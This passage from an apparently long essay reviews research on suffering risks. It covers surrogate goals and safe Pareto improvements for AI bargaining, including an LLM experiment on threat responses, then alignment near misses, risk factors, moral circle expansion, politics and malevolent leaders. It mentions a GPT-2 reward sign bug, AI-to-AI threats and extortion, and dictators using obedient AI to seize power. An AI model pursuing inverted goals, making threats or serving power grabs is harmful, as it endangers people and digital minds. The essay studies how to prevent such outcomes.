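| One sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last case, but their formula gives −4.) The extra value comes from both countries claiming the full seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement. This arrangement is worth 8 to one country and −1 to the other, a total of 7, but neither would claim the full seaway without a joint promise. Each country's payoffs have changed by the same formula, so the incentives are the same as before. If both play as they would have played the real dispute, neither can end up worse off.

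Surrogate goals would remove the harm altogether, whereas here two answers of "navy" still lead to war half the time. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) does better on this point by adding an outside bettor. In the game of Chicken, two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9, and every other outcome is worth a total of 6. The players again choose on paper, and they sell an outsider a promise to pay 24 if both answers are "dare". In that case they play a harmless outcome worth 6 and pay the 24, which leaves them 18 down in total, the same as if both had actually dared. A buyer who puts the chance of this at 1 in 36 should pay up to two thirds of a unit for the promise, and the players share that money whatever happens.

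The scheme replaces the collision with a payment, much as Bob's murder was replaced with a sphere. But it assumes that players can transfer value without loss and have unlimited budgets, which is hard to imagine when their survival is at stake.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Combining paper games with payments between the players made safe improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did. It also gave the players more to disagree about, because they still have to choose one improvement from many. Changing the representatives' goals, the approach closest to Baumann's, tended to give them less to disagree about.

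Even when an improvement exists, each side must want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that commit themselves through computer programs. One type of program bargains as it otherwise would, but if conflict follows, it proposes a less destructive outcome and accepts if the other side's proposal matches. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each agent prefers to use such a program.

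In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. This weakens Baumann's claim that such measures are neglected, at least for protection against threats. The Center worries that early AI systems or their developers could rule out these agreements by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

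Moral hazard is also a problem, since an agent that expects conflict to be harmless may demand more. One proposed remedy, inspired by Baumann's threatener-neutrality, is for the agent to make the demands it would make if it knew the other side would not take part.

### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals when they wrote *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They gave language models the surrogate goal of preventing others from burning money. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, the rival threatens to burn $100 instead. Either threat costs the rival the same, but burning the money does the business no harm. A model that has adopted the goal should give in to both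 threats equally often. The team compared the models' responses across 101 scenarios, sampling 20 answers for each.

Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Splitting the task into separate queries worked better. The model first checks for a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally answers the rewritten version. The final query doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't reason that burning money is harmless. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) reproduced the desired responses slightly better but had larger side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn without any threat, it changed the model's decisions by about 9%, compared with 1 to 5% for the separate queries.

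The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all long out of date, and they could only give in or refuse. The team had to write special instructions because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones. More important for Baumann's proposal, the experiment covered only the target of the threat. No threatener had to decide whether the surrogate goal was genuine or worth targeting, so the problems of credibility and private information remain untested. A threatener who believed the goal was genuine would still have no particular reason to prefer threatening to burn money, since the model was meant to respond equally to both threats. To address this, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats.

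### Near misses and the effect of alignment on s-risks

Baumann wrote in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* that it would be a "striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. He considered alignment and worst-case safety measures complementary and expected few conflicts between them, because designers build artificial agents from scratch and can include both.

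One commenter replied that general methods often serve many purposes. For example, Google answers very different queries with the same algorithms, and a procedure that sorts numbers can also sort words. Baumann, apparently the author of the response, agreed that people could in principle align an AI with any goal, including preventing s-risks, but he expected them to choose "human values" or some economic goal in practice. Although he was proposing a technical field, he conceded that this choice might no longer be a technical problem.

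Another commenter, apparently Lukas Gloor, accepted that the coincidence was less striking than Baumann had suggested, but argued that the worst failures would come from near misses, in which alignment works in some respects but goes wrong overall. An AI with no interest in minds might fill the universe with something lifeless, whereas one that has learned what humans care about could, through a small error, create vast numbers of minds in terrible conditions. He called many of Baumann's technical ideas, and most of his own earlier ones, too "clumsy" to compete with the best alignment approaches. He favoured research on bargaining and threats, including surrogate goals, and on using AI for decisive tasks without first specifying all of human values.

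Baumann wasn't convinced that near misses were the main danger. A completely misaligned AI could also cause suffering as a side effect, or come into conflict with aligned AIs. Even if alignment work as a whole had made near misses possible, more of this work might make them rarer. Nobody has measured how extra research would shift the probabilities, but if it moved four percentage points from complete failure to near miss and six from near miss to success, near misses would become two points less likely. If the two figures were swapped, near misses would become two points more likely.

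Gloor thinks alignment is probably good by the standards of people who want above all to prevent suffering, especially if researchers take precautions against near misses. He has since written that the effect of additional alignment work is hard to judge, partly because companies would try to align their AI anyway. He expects measures aimed directly at s-risks to matter more.

The dispute resurfaced on the Effective Altruism Forum when MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, pointed out that some futures in which AI kills everyone contain little suffering, so safety work that prevents extinction could lead to something worse. A safety researcher posting as steve2152 replied by comparing building AI to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want. Elsewhere on the board are AIs with distorted versions of human goals, some of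 them horrific, and a dart that misses the board produces an AI that doesn't care about minds at all. Better aim would be dangerous if people would otherwise miss the board. But he expected them to hit it without help from safety researchers, because everyone who builds AI wants it to do something useful. Better aim would then bring them closer to the bullseye.

MichaelStJules doubted the last step, because an AI closer to human values may also create more minds, and there may be more conflict over them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, agreed that teaching an AI human values makes it more likely to represent and pursue the worst outcomes. A small technical error could be enough to make it pursue them. While OpenAI was training GPT-2 on human ratings in 2019, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write what people rated worst. steve2152 saw this as a reason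 to do more safety research, because somebody has to study such errors, and researchers might conclude that nobody should try to give AI the whole of human values. MichaelStJules replied that publishing even useful findings could cause unforeseeable harm.

Later developments in AI support steve2152's view in the dartboard argument. Leading models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they have a concept of suffering before anyone tries to align them. It is therefore hard to argue that stopping alignment research would keep AI safely indifferent. But we still don't know whether the next improvement in alignment would lead towards success or a near miss.

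AI may not need to be aimed so precisely. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview, Christiano said he once thought AI must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had since come to think it was enough for AI to respect their short-term preferences, so that people stay informed and can correct its course. Such an AI would need a less complete model of human values, and a small error in that model might do less damage.

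Christiano gave a practical reason for working on alignment, calling it "a really natural way for me to work on it directly". Tractability is a serious objection to focusing on s-risks, because someone can consider them worse than misalignment and still find alignment easier to make progress on. Research on conflicts between advanced AIs has to anticipate what those systems will be like and how they will treat one another, and Baumann concedes in his introduction to the field that early technical work may become useless if AI changes fundamentally. Gloor answers that an AI's goals persist, so shaping them early could influence the distant future without a detailed forecast. Asked in 2020 for the most likely reason that s-risks might not be worth working on, Baumann said they could turn out to be too improbable, or too far off for anyone to influence yet, though he believed neither.

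## Values, politics and malevolent leaders, 2019 to 2022

From 2019, Baumann also looked for work that depends less on forecasts about future AI than technical research does. He asked which conditions in society would make many different s-risks more likely or more severe, and called these conditions risk factors.

### Risk factors

Disaster planners already use the term. A weak government doesn't cause an earthquake, but it makes the rescue slower and the death toll higher. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), Baumann lists four such factors:

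- advanced technology, especially space colonisation and the ability to create digital minds, which raises the amount of suffering anyone could cause
- too little effort to prevent s-risks, because powerful people don't know about them, are racing competitors or don't care about the victims
- weak security and law enforcement, which leave nobody able to stop those who want to do harm
- polarised and widely diverging values, which make compromise harder and conflicts worse

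Ajantaival (2025) recounts in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* that another version of the essay compares risk factors to a poor diet and lack of exercise. Both raise the risk of many diseases, so a doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which one the patient would otherwise get. Similarly, someone can work against polarisation without predicting which conflict it would contribute to. DiGiovanni sees a similar advantage in broad measures such as stable political institutions, which could improve a wider range of futures than a measure aimed at one scenario.

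Baumann guessed that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because good conditions in one area can make up for bad conditions in another. Even if technology is advanced and few people care about suffering, those few can win protections that demand little of others as long as the government looks for fair compromises, much as animal advocates have won better stunning before slaughter. If politics fails too, they win nothing. The factors can also worsen one another. Polarisation can help a cruel leader to power, and that leader can then block efforts at prevention.

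As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose expected suffering is 1 in a world with no risk factors and each factor triples it. One factor raises it to 3, and four raise it to 81. If each factor added 2 instead, four would raise it only to 9. When the factors multiply, removing one from a world with four prevents 54 units of suffering, while removing the only factor from a world with one prevents 2.

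Ajantaival concludes that people should keep all the factors at fairly safe levels instead of trying to eliminate any one. This makes sense if the first improvements in each area are much easier than the last, which is plausible. It doesn't follow from multiplication alone, because if the factors multiply, halving any of them halves the total, and eliminating one on which all the others depend would remove the danger altogether.

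The comparison with health has a weakness. Researchers have followed large numbers of patients and found that exercise helps, but nobody has observed an s-risk. Baumann's list rests on reasoning and on smaller catastrophes, so it could omit an important factor.

### Values and the moral circle

In *How can we reduce s-risks?* (2021), Baumann turns from risk factors to remedies. He calls the values of future decision-makers "arguably the most fundamental determinant of how the future will go". People's values affect what they do with the abilities they gain from technology and wealth. If AI systems obey their operators, as Baumann expects, the operators' values matter even more.

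Baumann's main proposal here is moral circle expansion, which means extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, such as animals and artificial minds. These beings can't protest or vote, so they depend on others to care about them. He also suggests promoting suffering-focused ethics, partly to counter the possible harms of a larger moral circle. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), he had considered other messages too, including general altruism and the idea of reducing s-risks itself. He thought it would take much more research to find out which did the most good.

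Whether advocacy is the best way to improve the future depends on lock-in, a state in which particular values or a power structure becomes permanent. If values keep drifting, later generations may abandon whatever advocates achieve today. If lock-in is far off, today's advocates could save their resources for better-informed successors. Advocacy now matters most if lock-in comes soon but still leaves time to change many minds.

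Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources could become locked in this century. This makes Baumann's concern with values more urgent but also counts against slow methods. A campaign that needs three generations to change public opinion would come too late if AI fixes the balance of power within twenty years. Persuading the people who train AI and write the rules for it might then matter more than persuading the public.

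Good arguments may also fail to change behaviour. In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Vinding recalls that Lewis Gompertz and J. Howard Moore made a strong case against exploiting and killing animals before factory farming began, yet people went on to kill animals on a far greater scale. This suggests that advocates should pay attention to economic incentives as well as arguments, and Baumann includes the development of cultivated meat among his examples of moral circle expansion. Gompertz and Moore were only two writers, though, so their failure doesn't show that organised advocacy is hopeless.

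Baumann also worries that aggressive campaigning would provoke a lasting backlash or draw altruistic movements into severe conflicts. In the 2019 essay he notes that even succeeding in making people more compassionate might increase deliberate s-risks. It could, for example, make extortion easier, because a threat to torture artificial minds only works on someone who cares about them.

Rozas argues in *Review of the book* (2023) that this worry is overstated, because the scenarios in which a larger moral circle backfires seem much less plausible than those in which it helps. But the size of the harm matters as well as its probability. If advocacy has a 90% chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 10% chance of causing 200, it causes 20 units in expectation and prevents only 9. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones. When Jim Buhler, a reader on the Effective Altruism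 Forum, asked whether anyone had made estimates, Baumann offered none. He said he was "fairly optimistic" about thoughtful forms of moral circle expansion but much less sure about funding PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative campaigns. He did not hold this view strongly and knew other researchers were less hopeful.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo have both since written books arguing that some AI systems may come to deserve much more moral consideration than they get. Baumann's goal doesn't require legal personhood for AI systems, since laws against cruelty protect animals without making them legal persons. A campaign to protect AI systems from suffering could therefore avoid the opposition that a campaign for personhood would provoke.

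### Politics and the rule of law

Better values do little good if political systems can't act on them. In *Improving our political system*, Baumann (2020) suggests aiming for a society that works well in 2100. He is particularly concerned about party polarisation in the United States. It makes fair compromise harder, weakens trust in public institutions and encourages people to treat politics as a battle between tribes. The remedies he mentions include public service broadcasting, compulsory voting and assemblies of ordinary citizens who deliberate on policy.

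In *Thoughts on electoral reform* (2020), Baumann wrote that even adding a runoff between the top two candidates would be a significant improvement on plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. Effective altruists who wanted reform mostly favoured approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. For parliaments, Baumann preferred proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote and tends to produce several parties that have to cooperate to govern. His book also suggests gradually replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones.

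Proportional representation doesn't always prevent disaster. Weimar Germany used it, and the Nazis still became the largest party and took power. A reform's effect on s-risks also depends on a long chain of causes, from voting rules to party behaviour to how a government acts in a future crisis, and each link adds uncertainty. Baumann's case requires better institutions to reduce s-risks on average, though not every reform has to.

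His proposals on law are more specific to s-risks. Modern states ban extortion, and the ban seems to work fairly well. Baumann wants legal researchers to find out how such laws could apply when the parties are nations, multinational companies or AI systems. Where no court has authority, international agreements could help, for example a United Nations convention against using AI to make threats. He adds that the laws would have to cover all forms of suffering, since a ban that protects only humans would leave an extortionist free to threaten digital minds.

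Baumann's essay on risk factors gives a reason to doubt that anyone could enforce such laws. He thinks strong defences may be an even bigger concern for s-risks than the weapons favouring attackers that worry many strategists, because nobody can deter or stop a ruler who is safe from attack. If civilisations settle distant galaxies, distance could protect each from the others, and a ruler could torture minds at home without fear of intervention.

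Baumann therefore wants rules for space before large-scale settlement becomes possible. He calls space at present a "free-for-all", which is too strong because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory there, but the treaty gives little guidance on how settlers should divide resources. He would also like to spread technological power so that no single actor could cause an s-risk, though he sees no concrete way to do it. Spreading power might prevent a cruel dictatorship, but it might also make a war of threats more likely, since he thinks conflict is more likely among many powerful agents than under a single dominant one.

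Vinding has argued that technical safety work is not the obvious priority even if AI will dominate the future. Laws and institutions affect who builds advanced AI, what they use it for and how they treat their rivals. Baumann similarly suggests that the best way to govern AI may have little to do with AI directly, and could simply be to improve relations between countries.

### Malevolent leaders

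Baumann's most detailed political proposals appeared in April 2020 in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020). Althaus and Baumann define malevolence by four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends, narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and sadists enjoy causing pain. Most people have slight tendencies of this kind, but the paper is about those in whom at least some of the traits are extreme.

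Althaus and Baumann observe that malevolent people often gain power, perhaps because they want it more and have fewer scruples about how they get it. Once in power, they can start wars, spread extreme ideologies and wreck the institutions that would restrain them. Advanced technology could make the damage permanent. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient superhuman AI and a way to live forever by copying his mind onto a computer, with nobody left to stop him from acting on sadistic impulses.

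AI may make it easier to seize power in the first place. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse an order or join a plot. A leader whose AI systems can do this work and obey nobody else needs far fewer people. This scenario fits Baumann's forecast, since the AI does what its operator intends. Making sure that no one person can command the AI systems a state depends on would help guard against it, without requiring anyone to judge a leader's character.

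The paper cites both historical and psychological evidence. Hitler, Mao and Stalin all showed signs of extreme malevolence and presided over some of the worst atrocities in history. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm, which suggests that personality made a difference. In surveys, people with more pronounced dark traits are more willing to support political violence. Another study found that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

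None of this establishes how much of the harm personality caused. Historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did terrible things, and unstable countries may produce both cruel leaders and atrocities. Althaus and Baumann accept that ideology has probably mattered much more than individual personality. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to the broader dangers they list "fairly weak".

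One reader argued that institutions explain repression better than character does. A dictator who depends on a small group of generals has good reason to reward them at everyone else's expense, whatever the dictator's personality. The reader cited the political scientist James Vreeland, who found more torture in dictatorships that allow several parties than in those that don't. If torture mainly served a dictator's sadism, one might expect the opposite. But the average torture scores were 3.1 with several parties and 2.8 without, a small gap compared with the variation among dictatorships of the same type, so personality could also matter a good deal.

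Althaus and Baumann's favoured remedy is a test for malevolence that people can't cheat. Existing tests rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass. The standard checklist for psychopathy also gives points for impulsiveness, although the most dangerous people are probably cold and manipulative with good self-control. They rarely end up in prison or therapy, where researchers would study them. Experienced politicians misjudge such people too. Truman, for example, came away from meeting Stalin with the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements.

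Better tests might draw on reports from former colleagues, or on brain scans that reveal pleasure at the sight of someone in pain. Even an accurate test could flag more innocent people than malevolent ones, because extreme malevolence is rare. Suppose 10 in 1,000 candidates are highly malevolent, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag 9 malevolent people and about 50 innocent ones. A larger share of those flagged would be malevolent if such people were much more common among those who seek high office, as the paper suggests they may be.

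Readers also doubted that anyone would use the test. Companies could already screen applicants for psychopathy but mostly don't, and no authority can make politicians take part. A party that rejects ruthless candidates might lose to one that welcomes them. Governments could also brand their opponents as psychopaths, a danger Althaus and Baumann themselves raise. Althaus replied to readers that he would keep the results private and use them only for very influential positions.

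Other proposals depend on future technology. If scientists learn to copy human brains onto computers, Althaus and Baumann would screen the first people to be copied for dark traits. They would do the same for people whose feedback trains powerful AI, and would design training environments that reward AI systems for cooperation so that the systems don't develop something like malevolence. Their most controversial proposal is that, if parents come to select embryos for other traits anyway, they could also avoid those with the highest genetic risk of dark traits, for example the top 1%. But a regime could use the same technique to breed obedience, and Althaus and Baumann consider public advocacy of the idea premature.

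They focused on personality partly because other approaches were crowded. They estimated that tens of millions of people already fight dangerous ideologies or work for political stability and the rule of law. This counts against much of Baumann's own political programme, because a few altruists can add little to defending democracy in general. His case is stronger for questions that few people work on, such as how laws against extortion would apply to AI systems.

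*Risks from malevolent actors*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that work on malevolence could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that the organisation knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas. Althaus appears to have become more pessimistic about technological solutions and more interested in investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers. These are easier to start now, and they help against corrupt leaders even if no one can measure those leaders' personalities.

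### Capacity building and the book

Baumann calls his priorities "current best guesses" and says the most important task may be capacity building, which means putting compassionate people in a better position to reduce suffering later. It includes research, contacts with influential people and a community with healthy norms that can last for decades. He warns against simply trying to convert as many people as possible, since a large movement with poor judgement could do harm.

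Someone who can't tell which measure is best has good reason to invest in people who will know more. But this helps only if those people keep their values and get a chance to act before the important decisions are made. Faster AI progress makes that less certain. Ajantaival adds an argument from Vinding, who points out that people in business, politics and games can't predict outcomes either and still find strategies that work. However, those people learn from wins and losses, and nobody working on s-risks gets that kind of feedback.

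In *New book on s-risks*, Baumann (2022) presented *Avoiding the Worst* as an attempt to build this kind of capacity. No comprehensive introduction to s-risks existed, and he hoped one would attract more people to the subject. The 105-page book brings together his work on types of s-risk, values, politics and AI, and is aimed mainly at effective altruists concerned with the long-term future. In an endorsement, the philosopher David Pearce called it one of the most important and disturbing books he had read.

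Rozas agrees with most of it but raises several objections. One is that the definition of s-risks depends on total suffering. A universe full of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of very mild discomfort, would count as an s-risk if it had enough people, because the total would be astronomical. Baumann could avoid this by counting only severe suffering, which is what people with suffering-focused views care about most. Rozas would also drop the requirement of astronomical scale and include any future with a substantial amount of suffering. That would make factory farming an s-risk that has already happened, and would bring Baumann's priorities closer to those of ordinary animal advocates.

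Rozas also accuses Baumann of overlooking fanaticism, the Pascalian problem of tiny chances, which Baumann had discussed in earlier essays. According to Rozas, the book puts the probability of an s-risk at no less than one in a thousand. People routinely insure against less likely dangers. But the problem still applies to individual action, because the chance that one person's work on voting reform or moral advocacy prevents an s-risk is far smaller.

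When a participant in the 2020 question session asked what success would look like, Baumann described a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises. People wouldn't have to make reducing suffering their top priority. If enough of them care a little, and institutions let them bargain, they can find arrangements that prevent great suffering without requiring much sacrifice from everyone else. His example was cultivated meat, which would spare animals while letting people keep eating meat.

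For the Center for Reducing Suffering, Baumann hoped that within ten years many more thoughtful people would share its concern and that s-risk research would be established in universities or other social movements. Another participant pointed out that other groups could bring this about even if the Center achieved nothing. Baumann had already acknowledged that the Center had no procedure for measuring its impact.
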